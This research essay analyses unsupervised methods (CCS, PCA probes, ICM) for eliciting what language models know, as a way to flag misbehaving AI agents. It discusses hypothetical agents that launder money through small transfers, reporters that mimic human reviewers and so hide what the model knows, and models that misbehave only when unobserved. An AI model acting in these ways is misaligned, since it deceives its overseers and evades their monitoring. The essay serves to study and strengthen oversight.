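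*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) later compared CCS and the PCA probe answer by answer. The two methods gave the same answer more often than unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. With ordinary prompts on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the PCA probe did at least as well as CCS.

A short calculation in Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, helps to explain the agreement. Take any direction in the activations, and let X and Y be the positions along it of the "Yes" and "No" halves of a pair. After the subtraction, X and Y both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

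Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, which makes a probe's answers confident. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the answers consistent. If every pair lies at +2 and −2, in either order, the variance is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. If both halves of every pair lie on the same side, at +2 and +2 or at −2 and −2, it is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

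A direction in which the halves differ strongly will therefore tend to have a low CCS loss. This suggests that CCS, like the PCA probe, favors *salient* features, meaning those the model represents strongly, although CCS can also amplify a faint difference by giving it large weights, which the PCA probe can't do. Researchers have since planted features that both methods found instead of truth.

### Any yes-or-no feature passes

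Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss can't tell truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Choose any such property and call it h. For example, let h be 1 if an agent's record mentions a large sum of money and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

Putting these values into the two terms gives

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0  
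confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers must be 0. Both terms are squares, so neither can go below zero. The final score is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. This probe therefore flags every record that mentions a large sum, and its loss is zero. The property doesn't have to be meaningful. A hundred records have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings, more than 10³⁰, and each has a probe with zero loss.

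A second theorem covers imperfect probes. The original confidence term depends only on how close a probability is to 0, which biases the probe towards low answers. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with a symmetrical version that treats 0 and 1 alike, the square of the smallest among p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For a pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency and confidence terms are both 0.01. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which leaves both terms at 0.01 but moves the final score from 0.85 to 0.15. The same change can be made on any subset of questions, so for every probe and every set of answers there is another probe that gives those answers at the same loss.

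The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a real probe could represent them. A CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations, so it can't look up an arbitrary list of answers. In the large-sums example, both halves of a contrast pair contain the same record and so the same sum. A direction that represented only the size of the sum would therefore have the same value in both halves. The consistency term would penalize a probe that used that direction to give confident answers.

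The probe could succeed only if the activations also contained some combination of the sum and the answer. Laurito and colleagues think they may, citing evidence that models have separate directions for whether exactly one of two features is present. Suppose a model has a direction that is on when either the sum is large or the text ends in "Yes", but not both. For a large sum, that direction is off in the "Yes" half and on in the "No" half, and for a small sum it is the reverse. The two halves then differ in a way that depends on the size of the sum, which is the kind of difference CCS is designed to find.

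CCS could still find the truth most of the time. But the theorems remove the reason to expect this in advance, because consistency alone can't produce it. The result must depend on which feature the model, the prompt and the training procedure happen to favor. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues using TruthfulQA, adding an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths made unsupervised probes on Chinchilla more accurate, although the effect was less regular on two other models. A laboratory with no labels for comparing prompts would find it hard to know which one to use.

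### Two reporters

Most of those 10³⁰ labelings are no threat, because no model would represent them. A thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published a year before CCS, suggests a more realistic rival to the truth. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a predictor, a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. The predictor can predict that picture only if it somehow represents the tampering.

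The developers want access to that knowledge. They add a second network, the *reporter*, which can use the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents about the room into an answer.
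- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The two give identical answers in training, so no measure of training accuracy can separate them. If the people who supply the labels sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces them. The reporters part ways only when a person would be fooled. For agents' records the difference would look like this:

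| Record | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent empties a customer's account into its own | Broke the law | Broke the law |
| The agent pays a supplier's invoice | Did not | Did not |
| The agent launders money through a month of small transfers | Broke the law | Did not |

Both columns satisfy the rule that CCS checks, because each reporter gives opposite answers to "the agent broke the law" and "the agent did not break the law". "A reviewer would conclude that the agent broke the law" is another yes-or-no property h.

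Unlike an arbitrary labeling, what people believe is something a real model could well represent, because predicting what people will write often requires some representation of their beliefs. A linear probe could then find the human-belief feature as easily as the truth. Burns has guessed that the truth-like features of current models roughly track what a person would say is true. His benchmarks can't be used to distinguish human belief from truth, because people are mostly right about film reviews and news topics.

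Unlike the training in the thought experiment, unsupervised methods use no human labels, so they aren't pushed towards copying human mistakes. But nothing in CCS steers training away from the human simulator either.

Training might favor the direct translator because it is simpler. Christiano and colleagues noted that the human simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons, whereas the translator needs only the link between each human concept and the predictor's representation. They weren't satisfied with this argument, because the translation could become very long if the predictor's model of the world were much more detailed than a person's, while the model of the person would stay the same size. The argument has a more immediate problem when applied to a probe on a language model. If the language model already simulates people's beliefs to predict text, its activations already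 contain the results of that simulation, and the probe needs only one set of weights to read off either those beliefs or the truth.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so for them one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. A laboratory choosing a classifier would also want to know how likely the failure is. Burns thinks the problem can be solved in practice, and his reply starts from the number of consistent alternatives to the truth.

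### Choosing among a few truth-like features

Burns accepts that a capable model would probably represent what people believe as well as what is true, and that CCS might find the wrong one. He expects there to be few such features, because representing whether people in general would believe a statement helps to predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates would believe it rarely helps unless the prompt mentions him. One could then search for every feature that passes the consistency test, perhaps by finding one and then looking for others that don't correlate with it. Choosing between two features takes one bit of information, and choosing among 1,024 takes ten.

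He also suggests a way to obtain that bit without labels, which is to compare the features on questions too hard for any person and keep the one that stays confident. The human-belief feature should be close to 50/50 on such questions, because people would answer "I don't know", while the model's own knowledge should give a confident answer.

This test would separate the two reporters on a question that people know they can't answer. It would not separate them in the vault, where a person watching the video is sure that the diamond is safe, or on the laundering record, which a competent reviewer reads and approves. People can also grow more confident in a wrong answer, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did. CCS may make the test harder still, because its confidence term penalizes intermediate probabilities. A probe trained on the human-belief feature might therefore lose the uncertainty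 that was supposed to identify it.

A model may contain many consistent sets of answers. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and many famous people, because these help predict text from the internet. To see how large the number could get, suppose a model stores d facts in d separate activations, each of which is +1 for a statement that affirms the fact and −1 for one that denies it. Each of the 2ᵈ directions whose weights are all +1 or −1 then gives opposite values to every claim and its denial. Picking the one that matches the truth takes d bits, as much information as a label for every fact. Real models probably don't store facts this neatly, but if they group facts by who believes them, the groups could also combine in many ways.

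If there were only two features to choose between, one record on which they disagree would be enough, provided someone knew the right answer. A laboratory could get such records from investigations that later exposed laundering, or by having a trusted employee arrange transfers meant to fool the reviewers and record their purpose. Christiano and colleagues examine the second method for the vault, where one person tries to fool another and then supplies the labels. This would rule out a reporter that imitates the ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an exceptionally thorough person who checks for every trick people know of. That reporter would still miss a scheme that no person could have thought of.

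So Burns's reply looks reasonable if there are few rivals, and it would then need only a little outside information. How many rivals there are is an empirical question, and we can't tell from the benchmark results above.

### Does mutual predictability help?

Unlike CCS, ICM also requires mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues consider the main reason for its success. This requirement rules out almost all of the labelings in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems. If the labels are random, the model can do no better than assign each one a probability of 0.5. With α = 50, each label then changes the score by 50 × ln 0.5, or about −34.7. If the labels instead follow a concept the model has learned, and the model assigns each one a probability of 0.9, each label lowers the score by only about 5.3.

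The human simulator's labels also follow a concept the model has learned. Suppose the model could predict a reviewer's verdict on a record with probability 0.95 and the correct verdict with probability 0.9 (these numbers are invented). The reviewer's verdicts would add about −2.6 points per label. Over 1,000 records, they would score about 2,700 points higher than the correct verdicts, so a search that worked perfectly would choose the reviewer's verdicts.

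Whether the numbers would turn out this way depends on what kind of mistakes reviewers make. Careless slips are hard to predict, so they would lower the score of the human-belief labels. But if reviewers always overlook payments split to stay under a reporting threshold, the model can learn that pattern from a few examples. Systematic errors like this are the ones a laboratory most wants its classifier to avoid.

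The blog-author task is some evidence in ICM's favor. ICM was far more accurate than the annotators, so it didn't settle on their guesses. But the training text probably contains many posts by people who mention whether they are men or women and hardly any guesses by annotators, so the human-belief feature may have been too weak for ICM to settle on. That feature could be stronger for questions of law or morality, because the training text is full of people's verdicts on them.

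Mahbub and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They used the same base model to predict the opinions of different groups, many of which disagree with one another. The model must therefore be able to support several coherent labelings of the same questions, and mutual predictability can't identify the true one. The prompt has to identify it by naming the concept. "Would a reviewer object to this?" and "Did the agent break the law?" may lead to different searches, but asking the second question can't guarantee that the model won't answer the first instead.

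### Adding more rules

A method could also require more than consistency under negation. For example, it could require that "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true, or that whatever follows from a true claim is also true. Such rules would eliminate many of the features that CCS accepts. A probe that sorted statements by whether they contain large sums, for instance, would soon break the rules in its answers about combined statements.

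Logic rules out a set of answers only if they could not all be true together. The human simulator's answers could be. In its version of the laundering record, the transfers are unrelated payments to suppliers, which are lawful, so the agent did nothing wrong. In the direct translator's version, the transfers move one sum in disguise, which is laundering, so the agent broke the law. The two versions differ on a fact, but neither contains a contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about simulated beliefs in general and expect it to apply to future methods with stricter rules. Laurito and colleagues concede that their improvement to unsupervised probes does not solve this problem.

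Strict consistency rules might reject a feature that copied real people's beliefs exactly, because real people contradict themselves. They could still accept a feature that copied the beliefs of a careful reviewer who never contradicts himself but lacks a crucial piece of information. The rules could also penalize the feature that the laboratory is looking for, because a model's own knowledge may contain contradictions.

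Other proposals go beyond checking logical consistency and look for signs that a reporter is ignoring hidden facts. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same, even if the diamond is present in one case and missing in the other, so its answers would vary less than the direct translator's. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the vault report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one possibility that fits what a person can see, then answers as if it were true. For the laundering record, it might invent a guilty story one time and an innocent story the next, choosing each as often as a reviewer would think it likely. Its answers would vary as required and be consistent within each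 story, but they would contain nothing that the reviewer didn't already know.

Comparing answers across similar cases looks more promising. The laboratory could take two records with the same transfers and add to one of them a note in which the agent explains that it is splitting the money to avoid a report. A human simulator would flag only the record with the note, and the difference between its answers would expose it. Christiano and colleagues discuss a check of this kind for the vault. They worry that training would then produce a reporter that passes whatever comparisons people can make without being honest elsewhere. They suspect that such a reporter always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

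Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", however, because the amount of computation the deception takes also matters. A reporter without information about which cases will appear together has to keep its false answers consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons. At some point it may take less computation to report what the predictor represents, and training that penalizes computation would then favor the direct translator. They had not found a check for which they could show this, but they did not rule one out.

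## Features that a model notices more than truth

Many features of a set of records can satisfy the rules in CCS and ICM, so the result depends on which one a method finds first. Researchers call this the most *salient* feature. For the law-breaking classifier, it might be the tone of the agent's notes rather than whether the agent broke the law.

Under this definition, salience can't explain why a method fails. If a classifier follows a professor's opinion instead of the right answer, calling the opinion "more salient" only restates what happened. Salience can explain the failure only if someone can measure it separately from the method's results and use it to predict what the method will find.

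### Measuring salience separately

Laurito and colleagues define a salient feature as a direction along which the activations vary a lot. Under this definition, saying that the PCA probe finds salient features is nearly circular, because PCA looks for variance directly. The same claim about CCS is an empirical prediction, since the CCS loss has no explicit variance term.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, provide evidence from Llama 2 7B that a probe's accuracy can depend on the confidence term. When they replaced the term with other ways to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, accuracy on simple statements about cities fell from 99% to 67%. With the confidence term alone, it was 98%. The term seems to matter because a probe can most easily give confident answers along a direction where the activations are spread out. On movie reviews,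 adding the term did turn the probes towards the directions of highest variance.

This bias is a problem when the wanted feature is faint. A pair at +2 and −2 is exactly as consistent as a pair at +0.1 and −0.1, but CCS reaches confident answers much more easily with the first. Schouten and Bloem measure consistency relative to the spread, which treats the two pairs alike. Their method was about as accurate as CCS, and it also gives each direction a score for how well that direction separates the halves of the pairs. The datasets on which CCS gave different results from different random starting points were those whose contrast pairs failed to isolate a single feature. A laboratory could compute these scores without labels and use them as a warning that several features are competing, but it would not learn which of them is truth.

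### A search that prefers the professor

ICM does not use activations. In this kind of search, a feature is salient if the model can easily predict each of its labels from the others. This salience can also be measured independently of the search's result.

Suppose a dataset has 100 math items. Each contains two solutions, a statement that a professor agrees with one of them, and the question of whether the first solution is more correct than the second. The professor's choice is random. Suppose also that the model predicts each label with probability 0.95 when all the labels follow the professor, and 0.80 when they all follow correctness (these numbers are invented).

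| Labeling | Sum of log-probabilities | Share of correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Agrees with the professor" | 100 × ln 0.95 = −5.1 | About 50% |
| "Is correct" | 100 × ln 0.80 = −22.3 | 100% |

Both labelings satisfy the consistency rule. The professor never agrees with both solutions, so whenever "the first is better" is labeled "true", "the second is better" is labeled "false". Neither labeling has contradictions to subtract, so with α = 50 the professor's labeling scores −256 and the correct one scores −1,116. A perfect search would therefore choose the professor's labeling.

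More data would only widen the gap. Wen and colleagues offer mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many features satisfy logical rules, but here it leads the search to the wrong feature.

### Planting a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens to probes by adding distracting features to the data. They used Chinchilla and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of which had extra training to follow instructions. On each dataset they trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points, along with the PCA probe and a simple clustering method. They scored every probe against both the correct answers and the distracting feature.

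In the first experiment, the model read film reviews and the probes classified each one as positive or negative. A random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" after the answer, and the rest ended with "Shed". On Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The PCA probe and the clustering method sorted the prompts by the random word, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The setup made the word especially easy to detect, because the probes read the activations at the last token, which was part of that word. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, however, the PCA probe and the clustering method mostly still found the topic.

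In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. A single mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but the effect appeared in the instruction-trained T5 only after several mentions in which Alice insisted on her view.

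In the third experiment, the prompt included worked examples in which Alice answered correctly, except that she refused to identify any text as about a company because she opposed capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods still identified the companies correctly, and the instruction-trained T5 showed no effect.

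A supervised probe worked well on the same activations in all these experiments, so the activations contained the correct answers. It is less clear that the unsupervised probes had found Alice's *beliefs*. In the second experiment, the prompt includes a statement that Alice thinks the review is "positive" and ends with either "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could score highly on Alice's opinion just by detecting whether the two words match. Such a probe would still have failed to find the truth, but its score would be little evidence that probes pick up what people believe.

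The size of the effect also varies between models. When Laurito and colleagues used Mistral 7B to repeat the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, most CCS probes fell to chance accuracy on the reviews, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion. Probes on other models tracked it more often, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Laurito and colleagues did not replicate the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried.

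### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *cluster normalization*. It groups contrast pairs that have similar activations, then subtracts the "Yes" and "No" averages within each group instead of over the whole dataset.

To see why this could help, suppose that along one direction the difference between the halves is +3 for every "Banana" prompt and −3 for every "Shed" prompt. The overall average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the direction still separates the two words perfectly. But if the method puts the two kinds of prompt into separate groups, the group averages are +3 and −3. Subtracting each group's average leaves zero for every prompt, so the direction no longer separates the two words.

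To avoid removing truth in the same way, the method groups the pairs by the average of their two halves. One half is true and the other false, so the average should contain little information about which half is true.

| Distraction (Mistral 7B) | Probe | Ordinary subtraction | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
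| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The gains are large in three of the four rows. They depend on the distraction splitting the prompts into groups that a clustering program can find. A planted word or a repeated sentence is likely to split them this way.

### More realistic distractions

The word "Banana" at the end of a record is an artificial distraction. Canavan and colleagues looked for distractions closer to those that cause trouble in practice, such as deference to authority and political bias. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and ran the salience tests on the smaller one. The model had to judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning.

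Some methods only changed the prompt, which contained no examples, randomly labeled examples, or examples labeled by bootstrapping, a stand-in for the more compute-intensive ICM. Other methods used probes, including CCS, the PCA probe, a probe with random weights, and the easy-to-hard probe trained on comparing numbers. A prompt and a probe that had golden labels for the task itself served as upper limits.

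Canavan and colleagues used correct labels in two ways that make the unsupervised probes look better than they would in use, and the probes had this help even where they failed. First, they took activations from the layer where CCS had done best on ordinary GSM8K problems, which they could identify only with labels. The choice of layer matters because, as Wen and colleagues also found, the accuracy of CCS varies a lot from layer to layer. Second, like Burns and colleagues, they used labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", so an AUROC of 0.35 would count as 0.65. A laboratory might choose a layer using another task with known answers, but it could not choose the direction this way on its own records.

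In the math tests, each item contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and a distracting feature pointed to one of them at random. The other two datasets, LIAR (political statements rated by fact-checkers) and Civil Comments (readers' comments from a news site), already contained competing features.

| Dataset | What the prompt asked | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Is the first solution more correct? | A professor gave the same answer as one solution | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
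| GSM8K | The same | One solution had odd punctuation, such as extra exclamation points | Most stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | The same | One solution used the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | Is the statement factually correct? | Its political leaning | Nearly all matched the leaning better than the facts |
| Civil Comments | Is the comment sexually explicit? | Whether it was toxic | Most matched toxicity about as well or better |

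The professor result is better evidence than the Alice result that a stated opinion can displace the truth, because the model could not follow the professor just by repeating a word. The prompt said only that a professor had given a certain number as the answer, and the model had to answer "True" or "False". To follow the professor, it had to work out which solution ended in that number.

The model's reliance on the professor's opinion is arguably reasonable, because outside this dataset a professor's answer to a grade-school math problem is excellent evidence. The opinion is worthless here only because Canavan and colleagues assigned it at random, and the unlabeled examples contain no sign of that. The result matters because an unsupervised method has no way to discover that a source the model relies on has become unreliable, whereas a few correct labels could reveal it.

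The distraction was probably stronger because the model didn't write out its reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model can't easily check a chain of arithmetic in one step, but it can read the professor's answer directly from the prompt. A model that worked through the problem first might have a much firmer basis for its label. The study also didn't include fine-tuning or ICM itself, so its results don't show how well the strongest versions of these methods would do.

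Canavan and colleagues suggest that the three features added to the math problems did different amounts of damage because some were more salient than others. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure salience separately, so the explanation is circular in the way described above.

The LIAR experiment used prompts about political leaning and prompts about factual correctness on the same kind of statement. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method matched the leaning better than the facts. When it was about factual correctness, every method still did, except those that combined many PCA directions. If the other methods had followed the prompt, their answers would have changed with the question. Prompting uses the model's output and probing uses its activations, but both failed in the same way, so the bias toward political leaning seems to come from the model and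 not from one algorithm.

This may happen partly because the model lacks information about which statements are true. A small model may not have learned whether a politician's claim about a state budget was accurate, but it can usually identify which party would make the claim. If so, the methods had little information about truth to find. The classifier would still sort the statements into two well-separated groups, so the laboratory couldn't tell from the separation whether it had found truth or party.

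The evidence from Civil Comments is somewhat weaker. "About as well or better" includes some methods that matched both features equally, and bootstrapped prompting matched sexual explicitness better than toxicity. It's not obvious why bootstrapping would succeed on Civil Comments but fail on LIAR.

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization with CCS and the PCA probe on the math problems with a professor, but accuracy did not appreciably improve. They don't explain why this differs from the earlier results. One possible reason is that the professor named a different number in each problem, so the prompts didn't fall into two groups as they did with "Banana" and "Shed". Telling whether the professor agreed with the first solution requires comparing parts of the prompt, and a clustering program may not pick that up.

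### When a distraction helps

All these distractions had little or no correlation with the right answer, so following them brought accuracy down towards chance. In other datasets, the salient feature happens to be correlated with the truth, so a method that follows it will appear to work well.

Sorting by length can hurt or help a method's score, depending on the dataset. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026), a summary of the same research, partly attributes poor results at separating safe computer commands from malicious ones to features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so sorting by length didn't help. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) examined HaluEval QA, a benchmark that pairs accurate answers with made-up ones. The accurate answers averaged 2.3 words and the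 made-up ones 11.2. A simple classifier that saw only surface features of the answers, such as their length, reached an AUROC of 0.973.

An unsupervised method could do the same on HaluEval QA without representing truth. Its developers would see an excellent score and might then use the method on records where length is unrelated to truth.

### A concept the prompt does not identify

The opposite failure occurs when the wanted concept is not salient to the model. For example, when Wen and colleagues told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance at picking the one that mentioned the sun.

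The paper describes a preference for poems containing the word "sun" as a concept that is not salient to the model. The model can surely tell whether a poem contains that word, but it had no reason to connect the word with quality. If the prompt had asked which poem mentioned the sun, the task would presumably have been easy.

ICM's score might even have favored the sun labels. A rule based on a single word is simple, so once a prompt contained enough examples that followed it, the model might have predicted the rest very well. Either the model didn't pick up the rule from examples, or the search never reached a labeling where the rule was visible. The published result is only an accuracy figure, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

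For the laboratory, the equivalent would be a private rule that the model has never read, such as a ban on payments to a particular supplier. Searching for coherent labels, however thoroughly, can't be expected to recover that rule from the question "Did the agent behave properly?". This failure can be fixed simply by writing the rule into the prompt. On LIAR, however, most methods returned a different concept even though the prompt already named the right one.

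### False beliefs that people share

Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs first among the features that might be more salient than truth. Human beliefs are the most important of these distractions for unsupervised elicitation, because the method is meant to do better than people on questions they get wrong, and it can't do that if it returns what people believe.

Shared beliefs are also likely to be salient, because a model can easily predict mistakes that most writers make. Using opinion surveys, Mahbub and colleagues asked a model about two incompatible answers separately and checked whether it accepted one and rejected the other. It did so more often with examples labeled by ICM than with examples from the real survey results. The model may therefore represent a group's opinions as more consistent than the answers people actually gave. ICM's labels also brought significant gains for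 Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose views have less in common, which suggests that beliefs are easiest to find where a group agrees. However, opinions on policy aren't factual errors, and the prompts in this study named the group whose view the model was to give.

A false belief that reviewers share would also be much harder to notice than a professor's random opinion. If a classifier follows the professor and reviewers who know the answers check ten of its verdicts, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024. If a classifier instead copies the reviewers' own beliefs, which are right for 950 records out of 1,000, the reviewers will agree with every verdict they check, including any of the 50 that are wrong.

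None of the datasets above contains a distraction like a belief that everyone shares, which would be present throughout the model's training but invisible in the records. The professor's opinion comes closest, but it appears in the prompt, where a developer could see it and delete it. Political leaning is a natural feature of the statements in LIAR, but people can recognize it, and researchers already had labels for it.

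TruthfulQA comes closer in one respect, because its questions concern common misconceptions. ICM's accuracy of 90.9% there is some evidence that being common isn't enough for a falsehood to be labeled true. But part of that figure may come from the groupings that gave away information about the labels, and the wording of the answers may give away more. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers in a newer version of the benchmark, which pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. Without seeing the questions, the classifier was right 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% when its count of negative words was removed. Correct answers about myths often deny something, so a method could get some of them right by detecting negation instead of truth, although Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer to such a question is often the appropriate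 one. Surface features can't account for most of ICM's result, but they weaken it as evidence about human beliefs.

Even a perfectly worded benchmark could include only misconceptions that somebody has already corrected, because researchers must know the truth to grade the answers. The training text usually contains the correction as well as the mistake, so the model can learn from it that the belief is false. If nobody had corrected an error yet, the model would have to work out the truth from other things it had read.

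## Training sets with few or no examples of one kind

How much a feature stands out depends on the examples as well as the model. If nearly every agent in the laboratory's records obeyed the law, lawfulness hardly varies between records, so a method that looks for variation has little to detect.

The laboratory should expect records like this. One possible reason is that training worked and the agents rarely break the law. A more worrying one, given in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), is that a model may misbehave only when it believes it won't be caught. In either case the records could be 99% or 100% harmless, and the laboratory can't tell which without the labels it lacks.

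Benchmarks usually hide this problem. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which requires having the labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) argues that CCS may therefore depend on labels, and shows that an imbalanced training set can stop it from working. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise notes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Angsten and Hays had already studied imbalance for probes when Canavan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work on it in unsupervised settings.

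### What subtracting the average removes

The difficulty shows up along a single direction in the activations. Let y be +1 for a record where "Yes" is the right answer and −1 where "No" is. Suppose truth shifts the "Yes" half of each contrast pair by b × y and the "No" half by the same amount the other way:

position of the "Yes" half = a⁺ + b × y  
position of the "No" half = a⁻ − b × y

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the effects of the final word. CCS and the PCA probe both start by subtracting each group's average. If m is the average of y over the training set, those averages are a⁺ + bm and a⁻ − bm, which leaves

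b(y − m) and −b(y − m)

Since y² is always 1, each of these has variance b²(1 − m²). The table gives the positions of the "Yes" halves in units of b and the variance in units of b².

| Share of records where "Yes" is right | m | Position when "Yes" is right | Position when "No" is right | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
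| 100% | 1 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

When nearly every "Yes" is true, the average of the "Yes" group includes the effects of both truth and the word, so subtracting it removes both. The same happens when nearly every "Yes" is false, as it would be for "Did the agent break the law?", because the variance depends only on m².

A competing feature might split the records evenly and shift them by c along another direction. Its variance is c² whatever the share of lawful records. In a balanced set, truth has the higher variance if b is larger than c. When 99% of the records are lawful, b must be more than five times as large as c, and at 100% the competing feature always has the higher variance. CCS could amplify a small difference with large weights, but these would also amplify any noise along the same direction.

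The direction that tracks truth sometimes ranks second even on ordinary benchmarks. In COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, Schouten and Bloem found that the direction with the best contrast score separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, while the second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. On simple statements about cities, with activations read at the final period, the PCA probe's top direction was 51% accurate and the next was 97% accurate. An imbalanced training set would push the truth direction further down the ranking.

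Even correct labels don't help when the training set is completely one-sided. All the true halves are in one group and all the false halves in the other, and the subtraction has given both groups the same average. As Canavan and colleagues note in their blog post, a classifier trained on this data with a convex loss (one where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best) can't learn to tell "Yes" from "No" better than chance. The supervised probe is therefore no longer a real upper limit. For one-sided sets, the team had to use test labels to decide which end of the supervised probe's scale meant "true", as they did for the unsupervised probes.

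AUROC also does not reflect all of the damage, because it measures only the ranking. Suppose a probe finds the right direction in a set that is 99% lawful, and noise with a standard deviation of b/2 (an invented figure) blurs each position. The AUROC would be 0.998. But the lawful records would be centered only 0.02b from zero, so a laboratory that put its cutoff at zero would investigate about 48% of its innocent agents.

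### All wrong and all right

The derivation predicts the same failure whether every training example is true or every one is false. Canavan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter model, varying the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS and the PCA probe did clearly worse than on a balanced set, as predicted. When every solution was wrong, they did about as well as on a balanced set, or better. The team calls this second result surprising and doesn't explain it.

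The algorithms themselves probably aren't the cause. CCS is biased towards low outputs, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe forced to give a constant output would do best at 0.4. But the confidence term behind this bias treats the "Yes" and "No" halves alike, so it doesn't explain why wrong solutions would work better than right ones. The PCA probe also shows the same pattern without such a term. Choosing the direction by AUROC raises the scores at both ends.

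One possible explanation, which is a conjecture, is that y should stand for the model's own judgment instead of the golden label. A small model that answers without working through the problem will accept many wrong solutions. Suppose it judges 95% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones to be right (these numbers are invented):

| Training set | Share the model judges right | m | Variance left |
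|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Half and half | 67.5% | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All wrong | 40% | −0.2 | 0.96 |

This reproduces the observed pattern, including the slight advantage of the all-wrong set over the balanced one. The model may also represent some errors as much worse than others but represent correct solutions as similar, in which case truth would still vary within an all-wrong set. A researcher could test both ideas by training a supervised probe on balanced data and measuring how far each one-sided set spreads out along the probe's direction. The result may also be specific to one small model and one dataset.

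If either explanation is right, the good result gives the laboratory little reassurance, because it came from a training set full of failures, whereas the laboratory's records are full of ordinary conduct that the model would mostly judge lawful. Asking "Did the agent obey the law?" instead wouldn't help, because it only swaps the two halves of each pair.

### Looking for malicious commands

The second test was closer to the laboratory's problem. Canavan and colleagues used 3,438 sequences of ten shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Each sequence was either safe or malicious. The sequences came from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets. The prompt described what a system administrator was supposed to do, listed the commands, and asked whether they looked suspicious. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training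 set.

When 99% or 100% of the commands in the training set were safe, no method that used the set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe didn't depend on the share of safe commands, because it had learned its direction from labeled comparisons of numbers. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's activations contained enough information to do better, since CCS reached 0.75 with them on a balanced set.

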